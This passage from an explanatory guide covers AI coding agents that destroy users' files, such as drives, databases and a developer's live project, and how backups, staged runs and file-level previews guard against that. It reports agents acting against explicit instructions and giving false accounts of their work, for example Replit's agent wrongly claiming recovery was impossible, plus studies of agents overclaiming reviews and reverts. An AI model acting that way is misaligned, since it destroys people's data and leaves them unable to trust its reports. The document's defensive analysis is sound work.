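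Baude recovered his files through Dropbox, which keeps copies of a folder on its own servers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reports the recovery, and the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo translates a follow-up post in which Baude wrote that he had got everything back with Dropbox's help. Only NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* specifies that he used Dropbox's version history. All three reports rest on Baude's own posts, but he is best placed to know whether he got his files back, so the recovery itself is not in much doubt.

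Deleting a file from a synchronised folder normally deletes its synchronised copies too, as happened with the Davidov family's photographs in iCloud. Dropbox helped because it also keeps earlier versions and deleted files for a limited time, and deleting a file on the laptop doesn't erase those copies.

According to Prothom Alo, the agent offered to try restoring the files itself. Accepting would have been risky because it would have given an agent that had just deleted the originals by mistake access to the copies. A user also should not give up because an agent reports that recovery is impossible. Replit's agent once reported this falsely.

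In April 2026, an agent sent a single request that deleted PocketOS's database volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. The request also deleted the backups, because they were stored with the volume. PocketOS could then recover its data only from any copies that it or Railway had kept outside the volume.

Those backups would have let someone restore an earlier version of the database after a bad edit, but they didn't protect against losing the volume. The shadow repositories of Kilo and Docker Agent have the same weakness, because an agent that deletes the home directory containing them deletes every snapshot, however many there are.

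### Keeping the backup out of the agent's reach

The backup program should have its own account, with its password stored where the agent can't read it. If the program runs under the agent's account, the agent can usually do whatever the program can. The agent can also use any access token in a project file it can read, whatever the token was created for. A browser logged in to the backup service is just as dangerous if the agent can operate it.

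Separate credentials are less important if the agent's credentials don't allow deletion. Some backup stores have an append-only mode, in which a computer can add new copies but can't remove or overwrite old ones. Someone then has to delete old copies from another account, or the store fills up. Automatic clean-up can undermine this protection, because an agent that triggers enough new copies can cause the clean-up to delete the only good one without sending a delete request itself. Also keeping one copy from each day makes this less likely.

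Delayed deletion protects data that the agent or user has permission to delete. The service hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, such as the 30 days that saved the Davidov photographs. The period must be longer than the user takes to notice the loss. The agent must also be unable to shorten the period or empty the list of deleted items, because otherwise it could still erase the data, with two requests instead of one. Nor should the agent have access to the command for permanent deletion.

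At least one copy should be somewhere else, either on a disk that is usually unplugged or with a company that has no access to the original. This also protects against failures unrelated to agents, such as a stolen laptop or a closed account. The drawback is that this copy is older. If the student plugs in her backup drive every Sunday and the agent deletes her thesis on Saturday, she loses six days of writing unless a local snapshot survives. Frequent snapshots on the computer for small mistakes work well alongside an older copy elsewhere for large ones.

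Users also need to practise restoring files, because a backup can run without errors for years and still omit a folder they need. They may also have encrypted the backup and saved the password only in the folder they later lose. A useful test is to restore a few files to an empty folder, preferably on another computer, and open them. The test should include a large file, a recently changed file and a file that Git would ignore.

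One successful test is weak evidence that an undo or a backup is reliable. Sah and colleagues tried undo programs on different starting configurations before accepting them. With two configurations, 16.8% of the results were false positives, meaning that an undo passed but later proved unreliable. With 20, they observed none, though the stricter test also rejected some programs that worked. The equivalent for a personal backup is to restore from different dates and to repeat the test after changing computers or backup programs.

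### What no backup can reverse

Suppose the agent had also emailed the shortened thesis to the student's supervisor. The student can restore the file, but the supervisor still has the email. Restoring files also can't undo a payment, the publication of a web page or a request that deletes a volume at a hosting company. AgentRewind doesn't reverse such external effects, and Chen and colleagues treat them as irreversible once they have left the computer.

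Cordon therefore holds back an agent's messages and calls to outside services. It puts each one in an outbox with its destination, its contents and a record of the data that went into it, and releases it only after checking the whole task. Staging for files is similar, but the user can still undo a committed file change if a backup exists.

In the researchers' test, agents carried out 45 risky tasks, such as deleting a large number of files or sending out a secret. Without protection, the harmful action went through in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The perfect score deserves some caution because the researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for. Cordon also can't hold back an action by a plug-in it doesn't monitor. If an agent needs the reply to a message before it can continue, someone has to release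 the message early.

After release, the only remedy is compensation, a new action that makes up for the first. The student can send a correction, a shop can refund a payment, and a programmer can publish a change that cancels an earlier one. None of these restores the previous state, because the supervisor has already read the wrong version and the refund appears on the bank statement. For a deleted cloud volume, compensation means creating a new volume and filling it from a backup, if there is one.

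Rolling back an agent can make it repeat an external effect. AgentRewind doesn't resend messages from the part of the conversation it keeps. But if the agent sent an email after the point it returns to, its conversation no longer includes a record of that email, and the agent may send it again unless its note mentions it. Cordon gives each outgoing action an identifier and uses it to avoid sending the same action twice after a crash. Any system that lets agents go back needs a list of external effects that the rollback doesn't erase, so that both the agent and the user can see what has already left the computer.

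## Building a preview of a pending change

Nobody can take back a sent email or restore a file that has no copy, so the user has to stop such mistakes before the agent makes them. Most harnesses ask for approval by showing the agent's proposed command. This is easy to do because the harness already has the text, but the user needs to know what the command will do to their files. The harness can predict these effects in several ways, each of which misses different effects.

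### Approval requests that show a command

Zhong and colleagues traced 31 of their 290 reports to approval requests that users couldn't interpret. Some of these requests contained long, complicated commands. Short commands such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as hard to judge, because they run a script that the request doesn't show.

The researchers illustrate the problem with an edit of one word. They told Codex to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file one folder above the project. Codex asked for permission to run a script that spread over several lines. It checked that the file existed, prepared an error message in case it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. Only this part changed anything:

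```
sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo
```

Someone who has never used `sed`, a program for editing text, could not tell from the request how much of the file would change. The effect itself is easy to show:

```
- hello
+ replaced
```

Codex also offered to stop asking for permission to run `sed -i`. Accepting would have let Codex make any replacement in any file it could access. Approving only the exact script would be safer but pointless, because Codex would probably never write the same script again. YoloFS asks about the file's path instead, so the user's answer applies whichever program opens the file.

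The text of a command can also differ from what runs. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes a case in which Claude Code tried to empty a web application's cache folders. Its command started a second shell for each folder, which was meant to receive the folder's path as `$1` and run `rm -rf "$1"/*`. Because of how Claude nested the quotation marks, the first shell filled in `$1` too early, when it had no value. The second shell received `rm -rf ""/*`, which covers everything at the top of the filesystem that the account can delete. The correct cache path still appeared in the command, so a reader would have had to know shell quoting well to notice the danger.

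Gizmochina (2026) relays a Reddit post about a similar mistake on Windows. A user asked Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders. The script's quotation marks stopped working as intended when PowerShell passed the command to `cmd`, another command interpreter. The script wiped the F: drive, including the user's projects.

### Differences, dry runs and staged runs

When an agent changes a file with the harness's own editing tool, the harness has both the old and the new text before it writes the file. It can compare them line by line and show which lines the edit would remove or add. This works very well for source code and other plain text, but badly for photographs and for Word documents whose text the harness can't extract. The harness can't do this for most shell commands, because the new text doesn't exist until the command has run.

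A dry run asks the program that will make the change to report what it would do. With the option `-n`, for example, `git clean` only lists the untracked files that it would otherwise delete:

```
$ git clean -n -d
Would remove notes.txt
Would remove photos/
```

The second line could stand for one photograph or 15,000, because Git lists only a folder's name when Git tracks none of the files inside. The real command also needs the same options as the dry run. If the agent adds `-x`, Git deletes ignored files too, possibly including `.env`. According to Git's documentation, the command skips other untracked repositories inside the project unless `-f` appears twice, so a second `-f` can delete a whole other project.

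The copying program rsync also has a dry run, which matters most with the `--delete` option, because that option removes files from the destination if they aren't in the source. If an agent swaps the source and destination, a command meant to update a backup instead deletes the user's newest work. The dry run lists those deletions before they happen. According to the rsync manual, its itemised list will match the real run exactly, apart from deliberate trickery and failed system calls, and any other difference is a bug.

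That promise covers what rsync will do, but not whether the two folders match. By default, rsync compares only each file's size and modification time. If the contents differ but the size and time match, the dry run and the real run both skip the file.

Many programs, including `rm`, have no dry run. When an agent writes a deletion script, it can add a dry run that lists the files the script would delete. Any mistake in the script then affects the list as well as the deletion, but the list can still help if someone notices the files that shouldn't be on it.

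A staged run doesn't rely on the program to report its own changes, because the harness shows what the command actually changed in staging. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an attacker's script run with the command `./evil.sh`. The command doesn't show what the script does, but `yolo review` shows that it added the attacker's login key to the user's account, deleted a security log and moved itself to `~/.bashrc`, a file that the shell runs when it starts.

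| Preview based on | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Command text | The program and its options | What a script does, or which files a variable or wildcard covers |
| Line-by-line difference | Each changed line in a text file | Changes to photographs, or the effects of a command that hasn't run |
| Dry run | What the program expects to change | Anything the program leaves out of its report |
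| Staged run | Which files the command created, changed, deleted or renamed | External effects, and files it only read |

YoloFS partly fills the last gap by noting in the review any accesses it blocked or asked the user about. A user can then see that a build script tried to read their private login key, even though the attempt changed no files.

### From a command to a list of files

Suppose a user named Ana asks an agent to delete last year's exports from her reports folder, and the agent proposes `rm -r "$OUT"/2025*`. A harness could turn this into a preview and control the deletion as follows:

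1. **Expand variables and wildcards.** `$OUT` stands for `/Users/ana/Reports/exports`, and `2025*` matches twelve folders there.
2. **Resolve links.** Find out where each path leads and whether the command would enter a linked folder or only remove the link.
3. **List the affected files.** Record whether the command would delete, replace, move or create each one.
4. **Measure them.** Record each file's size, the time of its last edit and the number by which the filesystem identifies it.
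5. **Look for usable snapshots.** Check that a snapshot contains the current version of each file, and find out when it expires.
6. **Show the preview** to the user.
7. **Tie the approval to this list.** Compute a hash of the whole list and save it with the user's answer. If the list changes at all, the hash no longer matches and the harness has to ask again.
8. **Execute only the list.** The harness can delete the twelve folders' listed files itself, without running `rm`.
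9. **Compare the result with the list** and report anything that is missing unexpectedly or still there.

The first step is reliable only if the harness expands the command exactly as the shell will. In the cache accident, it would have had to work out how two shells would interpret the quotation marks. The harness also needs the value that a variable such as `$HOME` has in the shell that will run the deletion. Expansion helps even when the mistake is visible in the command. In the command that Willison quoted, it would have replaced `~/` with the full path of the user's home directory and a list of everything in it.

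In 2025, Google's Antigravity wiped a user's D: drive by running a delete command on the wrong path. The user was a photographer building a program to sort pictures by rating. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that he had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent was trying to clear the project's cache when it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, where `d:\` is the top of the drive. A preview reading "Delete everything on drive D:" would have made the mistake obvious, but Turbo mode would have skipped the preview too, unless the harness made an exception for whole drives.

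The agent blamed a system error for the wrong path, and nobody else has offered an explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire HDD without permission in catastrophic failure* quotes messages in which the agent also claimed that `/q` had made the command bypass the Recycle Bin. But `/q` only suppresses the confirmation question, and `rmdir` never uses the Recycle Bin. The photographer had copies of most of the files on another drive.

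Links are harder to handle because programs treat them differently. `rm -r` removes a symbolic link but leaves the folder it points to alone, while another program may follow the link and delete the folder's contents. A harness can have built-in rules for a few common commands, but not for a script the agent just wrote, so it should run the script in staging and take the list of changes from there. If staging isn't available, the harness should state in the preview that the effects are unknown: "This runs a script that can change any file in your Documents folder."

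Even the newest snapshot may not protect the user's work, because it may be older than the latest changes or the command may be about to delete it. To catch the second problem, the harness has to compare the location of every snapshot with the list from step 3. For example, a project's Git history can't count as protection if its `.git` folder is on the list.

### Files that change between approval and execution

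Ana's harness shows its preview at 14:00, and she approves it at 14:10. Meanwhile, a colleague adds a spreadsheet named `2025-corrections.xlsx` to the shared folder. If the harness now runs the original command, the shell expands the wildcard again and includes the new file, so Ana loses a spreadsheet that wasn't in the preview. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because the program checks one state of the files and acts on another.

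Deleting only the listed paths would save the new spreadsheet. It wouldn't help if Ana had added notes to one of the old exports at 14:05, because that file's path would still be on the list. The harness should therefore compare each file's size, modification time and identifying number with those in the list just before deleting it. If any of these values has changed, the harness should leave the file alone and ask again. Like rsync's comparison, this can miss a change that leaves all the recorded values the same. A hash of each file's contents would catch it, but the harness would have to read every file in full, first for the preview and again before the deletion.

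A path can also come to refer to a different file. If another program replaces a listed folder with a link to Ana's `Contracts` folder, the path `exports/2025-03/summary.csv` may refer to a file in that folder. The harness needs to resolve the links again before it deletes anything, and refuse any path that no longer leads to the same place.

Even then, a file could change between the last check and the deletion. The harness can avoid this by first moving the file to a holding folder on the same disk, which takes one quick rename. It then checks the file there and moves it back if it has changed. If the harness keeps the holding folder for 30 days, the user can also easily undo the deletion during that time. A program that already has the file open can still write to it after the move, but the change is kept in the holding folder.

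A staged run avoids one of these problems, because accepting it applies the changes the user has seen and doesn't run the command again. The original files may still have changed since the run, so the harness has to check them before overwriting or deleting them.

Tying the approval to a list of files could have saved the Davidov family's photographs. They would not have been on a list of temporary Office files, so a harness that enforced the list would have had to ask again before deleting them. Enforcing the list for a script requires a sandbox or a filesystem that blocks changes to all other files, because otherwise the script can delete files that aren't on the list once it starts.

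### What the user should see

People who don't program shouldn't need to know what `rm` means to protect their files. For Ana's exports, the preview could look like this:

```
Delete 1,204 files (3.1 GB)

Location:      Macintosh HD > Users > ana > Reports > exports
Last edited:   yesterday at 16:42 (budget-final.xlsx)
Includes:      sales-march.csv, customers.xlsx, budget-final.xlsx
Elsewhere:     2 files in Users > ana > Contracts
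Undo:          1,202 files until 14 December
               2 files in Contracts cannot be restored

[See all files]   [Leave out Contracts]   [Delete all]   [Cancel]
```

The first line uses the plain verb "delete" so that Ana knows what will happen, since "clean up" would be too vague. For an overwrite, the verb should be "replace", and the preview should show the old and new sizes so that a thesis shrinking from 2 MB to nothing stands out. Previews of overwrites are at least as important as previews of deletions, since harmful writes outnumbered deletions in the study of 290 reports.

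The full location distinguishes this folder from another one named `exports`. If the folder synchronises with iCloud or Dropbox, the preview should include a warning that the files will also disappear from the user's other devices. The number of files and their total size help catch mistakes in scale. Someone who expects to remove a few old spreadsheets would probably hesitate if the preview listed 300 GB of files.

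A recent edit date is a good sign that a deletion is a mistake, since few people want to throw away what they were working on yesterday. The example file names in the preview should be ones the user is likely to recognise, such as recently opened documents. A photograph is hard to recognise from a name like `IMG_4071.JPG`, so a thumbnail is better.

The preview lists the files in `Contracts` separately because Ana asked the agent to work only in `exports`. She can exclude them without cancelling the other changes. The harness needs a specified folder to identify such files, so if a user doesn't name one, it should prompt them to choose one before the agent starts.

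The preview should give the date until which the change can be undone, since many snapshots expire. "Can be undone" is misleading if two of the 1,204 files can't be restored. The harness should take all of this information from the filesystem and its own snapshot records, because the model may describe the change incorrectly.

### Showing thousands of files without hiding the important ones

Few people will read 5,000 file names, but a short sample can easily leave out the ones that matter. Suppose an agent is about to delete 5,000 build output files and three photographs in the same folder. If the preview shows ten names at random, the chance that at least one is a photograph is about 1 − (5,000 ÷ 5,003)¹⁰, or 0.6%. Showing the first ten names in alphabetical order may be no better.

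The harness should instead group the files by what will happen to them, their real location and their type. It can then put unusual files in groups of their own, however few there are:

- files outside the folder that the user named
- files without a usable snapshot
- files that the user edited in the last few days
- file types that are rare in the rest of the list
- version histories, login keys and settings

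The preview should count each file only once, even if it is unusual in several ways, so that the groups add up to the total in the first line and the user can see that nothing is missing. The three photographs might appear above the build output as "3 photographs, no other copy". A button can open the complete list for anyone who wants to search it.

If there are too many unusual groups to fit on the screen, the harness should combine them by their most important property. For example, if an agent reaches thousands of files through hundreds of links that all lead to the same folder, the harness can show that in one line instead of an unreadable list of links. Likewise, the preview should not show a large folder as a single item, as `git clean -n -d` does.

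### A cleanup that followed folder links

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. The developer told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went well, according to TechRadar. The eleventh required a new version of the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

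TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes how Claude wrote its own script to remove an old mirror because the existing program for building the mirror couldn't refresh it in place. The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another folder on the same computer. The junctions led to the developer's working files, and the script followed them and deleted everything it found. It removed 55,550 files, including 48,218 live files that the developer wanted to keep, in 103 seconds, which left little chance of stopping it by hand.

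The whole account comes from one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted. The news reports give the same numbers because they all use that post, so they don't confirm one another. Still, the numbers are consistent with each other, and the reported mistake is easy to make in a Python script.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that Claude wrote the script in Python and meant it not to follow symbolic links. A Windows junction is a different kind of link. Holmquist (2015), in *os.walk always follows Windows junctions*, showed that `os.walk`, Python's standard function for visiting every folder inside another, enters junctions even when the programmer sets `followlinks=False`. Python's ordinary test for links doesn't recognise junctions either. Python later added a separate test for them in the change *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction*.

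TechRadar gives a slightly different explanation, in which the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders below them. That is also possible, because once a script has gone through a junction, the folders on the other side are ordinary folders, and no test for links would flag them. Without the script, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a programmer who read the code before approving it might have seen the safeguard and assumed that it worked.

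An approval request for this script would probably have looked like the middle column below. The command is a stand-in, since the script's real name isn't public. The right-hand column uses the numbers from the post.

| | Command-level preview | Effect-level preview |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Run `python clean_mirror.py` | Delete 55,550 files |
| In the old mirror | Not shown | 7,332 files |
| Outside the mirror | Not shown | 48,218 files in the live project, through 614 folder links |
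| Version history | Not shown | Git's stored file contents and history |
| Undo | Not shown | No usable snapshot found for the live files |

The middle column gives the developer no reason to refuse, because the command appears to remove the old mirror, as they wanted. The third row of the right-hand column contradicts the instruction to leave the original files alone.

As the fourth row shows, the developer couldn't restore the files from Git because the script had deleted the `objects`, `refs` and `logs` folders inside `.git`. According to Centrum.cz, Git's index still listed 7,221 paths, but the contents were gone. The developer admitted in the post that they hadn't been using GitHub properly. A complete copy there would have survived. A harness that checked for usable snapshots would have found the Git history on the deletion list and ruled it out as a backup.

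Neither YoloFS nor OverlayFS runs directly on Windows, so the developer couldn't have used them to produce the right-hand column. Claude could have done a dry run by making its script print every file it was going to delete, but the paths might have looked harmless. A live file reached through a junction can appear as `mirror\data\prices.csv`, as if it were part of the mirror. The harness would have to resolve each path to find the ones that led to the live project.

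Counting the files would have been a useful second check. A count that doesn't follow junctions gives 7,332 files in the mirror, but the script's list would have contained 55,550. If the script had made its list first and stopped because the two numbers didn't match, it wouldn't have deleted anything.

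## How inaccurate summaries mislead users

A harness can count the files a command will delete, but it can't determine the purpose of the deletion. Approval requests therefore often include a short description written by the model, such as "Remove temporary files". Users who can't read shell commands may understand only this part of the request. But the same model chose the action, and if it based that choice on a misunderstanding, its description will usually contain the same mistake.

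### One misunderstanding, two mistakes

Suppose a student named Lena asks an agent to free up space on her laptop. A year ago, she tried out a thesis template in a folder named `tmp` and kept writing there. The folder now contains 211 old installers and cached downloads, along with `thesis.docx`. Her backup program skips folders named `tmp`, so the laptop holds the only copy of her thesis.

The agent sees the folder's name, takes the contents for leftovers and proposes to delete everything:

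```
Remove temporary files (212 files, 3.4 GB)
```

The count and size in the summary are correct, but the word "temporary" is wrong for one of the 212 files, and Lena relies on that word. Asking the agent whether it is sure wouldn't help much, because it would probably look at the same folder name and reach the same conclusion.

A summary of a planned deletion is most useful as a check when its errors have different causes from the agent's errors in choosing files. Suppose an agent picks a wrong file in 1% of deletions. If the summary hides the mistake in 10% of those cases, for unrelated reasons, a harmful deletion looks harmless once in 1,000 deletions. If the summary always repeats the misunderstanding behind the deletion, this happens once in 100.

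An agent can mislead a user without being dishonest. *MCAIR* (2026) defines false reports of completed work as a mismatch between the report and the record of what the agent did, without assuming any intention to deceive. The same definition suits previews, since Lena loses her thesis whether or not the agent meant to mislead her. Text that an attacker has planted in a file or web page can also distort an approval message.

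### Six kinds of error

| Error | What the agent writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | "Delete the old exports" | The command deletes a folder named `exports` in another project |
| Omitted items | "Delete 40 duplicate photos" | The command also deletes the file with the album's captions |
| Reassuring label | "Restore clean settings" | The command overwrites the only copy of the user's passwords |
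| False promise of undo | "You can get these back from the Trash" | The command is `rm`, which doesn't use the Trash |
| Intent instead of effect | "Move the invoices to the archive" | The archive disk is full, so the copying fails, but the script still deletes the originals |
| Stale description | "Your backup has all of these files" | This was true on Sunday, but the user has since rewritten two of them |

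These examples are invented, but researchers have documented similar errors in programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted the mistake. In one, the user wanted an error message to appear on a particular card. The agent edited a similar list on the settings page instead and reported that the message would appear on the card. Checking only whether anything had changed would not have exposed the error, because the agent had made an edit.

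Agents can also leave unrequested changes out of their summaries. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks while appearing to complete their work. A summary that covers only the requested task would not mention those files.

In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, the reassuring label was "All clean". The agent had run a program that checks code for errors, but kept only one line of its output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The program can print that line even when it finds problems, and a later check found a problem.

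*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes an agent's false claim that it had undone a change. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing existing code, but it changed a configuration file. When the developer objected, the agent claimed that it had reverted the file and that `git diff`, which lists changes, showed none. According to the developer's report, the changes were still there. A user who believes such a message has no reason to look for a backup.

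Yang and colleagues also found an agent that reported the intended effect of its code as the actual effect. It added code to create missing database tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but the code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

One agent relied on outdated evidence when it reported that a repaired version of a program was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but its result applied to the previous version, which was still running.

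### How often descriptions and actions disagree

The available studies cover code review and reports on finished programming work. They show how reliably agents describe what they do, but they didn't examine previews of file deletions, so they can't establish how often those previews are wrong.

Yang and colleagues estimated how common false reports are by comparing the claims in 435 work reports with records of the agents' work. The reports came from a public collection of conversations between developers and agents, with at most one taken from each session. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of these had two or more such claims. In the admitted cases, 69% of the faulty claims overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13% misreported a number, an action or the result of a check, which are the kinds of claim a deletion preview mostly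 contains. The 37% rate may therefore be too high for previews.

Pull requests are a closer comparison. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, and reviewers usually read its written description before deciding whether to accept it. For *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) ran a scoring program on 23,247 pull requests by agents, which flagged 406 (1.7%) as having descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by hand. Of these, 45% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made and 22% left out significant changes. In a file preview, omissions would be more dangerous than false claims, because the user loses nothing if an agent announces a deletion it doesn't carry out.

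The 37% and 1.7% figures differ partly because they count different things. Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one wrong claim, whereas the scoring program was meant to flag descriptions that clearly didn't fit the whole change. The program also made errors. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, it missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of the descriptions it flagged weren't clear mismatches.

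Reviewers accepted 28% of the pull requests flagged for inaccurate descriptions and 80% of the others, but much of this gap is due to GitHub Copilot. More than half of the flagged requests came from Copilot, which mostly announced changes it hadn't made, and reviewers accepted only 8 of its 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Reviewers therefore accepted most of the other agents' badly described changes, though the data don't show whether they missed the errors or considered them unimportant.

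*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 accepted pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, and found that the agents' descriptions resembled the code changes about as closely as people's did, or slightly more. People write inaccurate descriptions too, so an agent's summary may be no worse than a colleague's. However, the comparison measured shared words and related meanings, which is a poor way to find a single important omission. For example, the summary "Remove temporary files" fits 211 of Lena's 212 files. When Gong and colleagues tried a related method, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct.

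An agent may also claim to have checked files it never opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files. A program checked the record of each run and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213, so the reports on about 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about the gaps.

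The researchers designed these tasks to be demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work. Even so, Lena's agent could write "I checked the folder and everything in it is temporary" without having opened her thesis.

Better models may not remove the problem soon. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 programming sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate reports by the agent played a part in 23% of them. Such episodes became less common overall, but the share with inaccurate reports grew. Yang and colleagues drew on some of the same conversations, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

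In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of user reports involved a false account of the agent's actions. Like the previous count, this one depends on users noticing the error. One user discovered only later that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had.

### Whether people catch the errors

In a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. When ChatGPT was wrong, their final answers agreed with it 9 times and disagreed 4 times. Asking it follow-up questions didn't make their answers more accurate, which is another reason for Lena not to rely on asking "Are you sure?"

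People may catch more errors when they know they are supposed to look for them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants gave feedback on AI-written plans and drafts. They judged work with errors correctly more often than work without errors, so they also found fault with good work. Someone approving the tenth routine clean-up of the day is unlikely to read as critically.

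None of these participants was deciding whether to delete files. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted errors in AI-written summaries and counted how many turned up in participants' own summaries. Researchers could adapt this design to previews by hiding a thesis in a list of temporary files and counting how many people approve the deletion.

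### The Replit database that was not lost

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change anything, but it deleted the application's production database, which held the live data. The agent then told him that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version.

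Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on 19 July, in a post quoted in a report archived by the AI Incident Database. The agent could have found this in Replit's documentation. According to the passage quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes "any database changes". Fortune (2025) writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself.

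A message that wrongly describes files as recoverable can lead a user to approve deleting or overwriting them. Once files are lost, a false message that recovery is impossible can make the loss permanent. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore, or waited until the checkpoint expired. On a personal computer, someone who keeps working after such a message may overwrite deleted data that recovery software could have found.

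In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson explains that the agent "hallucinated" the claim and that the company now makes it search the documentation before it answers. That search would probably have prevented this error, but the documentation only covers what a rollback normally restores, so the agent would still need the harness's records to find out whether a usable checkpoint exists at that moment.

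### Would the remedies have saved the thesis?

Ordinary code can easily prevent arithmetic mistakes by counting the files. One of Yang and colleagues' agents created four new to-do files and reported that the number had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. Code can also supply full paths, which make a wrong folder easier to notice. But Lena's preview already had the right number and size, so code would have helped her only by sorting the files to separate one Word document from 211 installers and downloads.

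**The description beside the facts.** Yang and colleagues recommend showing a claim next to its evidence, such as "All clean" next to the line the checking program actually printed. Lena's preview could look like this:

```
Delete 212 files (3.4 GB) in Users > lena > tmp

211 installers and cached downloads
  1 Word document: thesis.docx, edited yesterday, no other copy

Agent's explanation: "Remove temporary files"
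```

Lena can now see that the explanation doesn't fit. The facts come first because someone who has already read "temporary" may only skim the rest. This reasoning is plausible, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how their proposals affect people's decisions.

The scoring program used by Gong and colleagues automatically compares the length of a description with the size of the change, the file types it mentions with those that changed, and its wording with the type of task. A harness could be stricter by making the agent choose from fixed labels and testing every file against the label's definition. If "temporary" means files ending in `.tmp` and files in the system's temporary folder, `thesis.docx` fails the test. Most of the old installers fail too, and Lena might ignore a warning about 200 files. If the definition includes everything in a folder named `tmp`, the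 thesis passes. Claims about undo are easier to check, because the harness only has to compare them with its snapshot records.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses a second model to compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the faulty claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were faulty. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found only 60%.

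FaithDetector's alarms would be less reliable if errors were rarer. If 10 of 1,000 one-sentence descriptions were wrong, then at the rates measured in the test, it would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 22 of the 990 correct ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

It also had a full record of finished work, which doesn't exist before a deletion. A reviewer that sees only the folder's name and the words "temporary files" may make the same mistake as the first model. It should at least receive the complete file list and Lena's original request. Even with a full list, a reviewer can miss harmful changes. In the YoloFS experiment, Claude accepted three because they seemed to fit the task.

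After execution, the harness can compare the result with the approved list and report any differences. This catches a script that deletes more than its description suggested. In Lena's case, the report would correctly state that the agent had deleted 212 files as approved. She could recover the thesis only if the report named `thesis.docx`, a snapshot held the file, and she read the report before the snapshot expired. The harness has to write the report itself because agents often fail to notice or disclose damage.

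### Accurate lists that nobody reads

People use summaries because a complete list can be too long to read and doesn't explain why files are being deleted. A complete list for the Windows clean-up that followed folder links would have had 55,550 lines.

Ordinary code can group a long list of files and put unusual ones at the top, but its rules don't always match what matters to the user. Lena's thesis stands out because it is the only Word document in the folder, but it might not if the folder also held 299 old drafts in Word. A model that reads the documents could recognise the one she is still working on.

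The harness can use that ability safely if the model is allowed to add warnings but not to hide files, change counts or mark anything as safe. A mistaken warning about an old draft wastes a few seconds of Lena's time, but mistaken reassurance can lead her to lose the thesis. The warnings also have to be specific. An agent that writes "This may delete important files" on every request will never be wrong, but users will learn to ignore it. Lena can check a warning like "`thesis.docx` looks like a thesis you edited yesterday".

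## When to ask first and when to rely on undo

Even an accurate preview protects files only if the user reads it before clicking "Allow", and software designers disagree about how often people do. Some want the user to approve every destructive action in advance, because the user knows best which files matter and some losses are permanent. Others expect people to approve requests out of habit, so they would rather let the action run and make it easy to undo.

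### The case against warnings

In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, an essay in the web design magazine A List Apart, the interface designer Aza Raskin argues that warnings cause people to lose their work and then blame themselves. People who have clicked "OK" on dozens of harmless warnings tend to click it again when the warning matters, an effect known as habituation. Raskin urges designers to accept that such mistakes will happen and to let users undo them.

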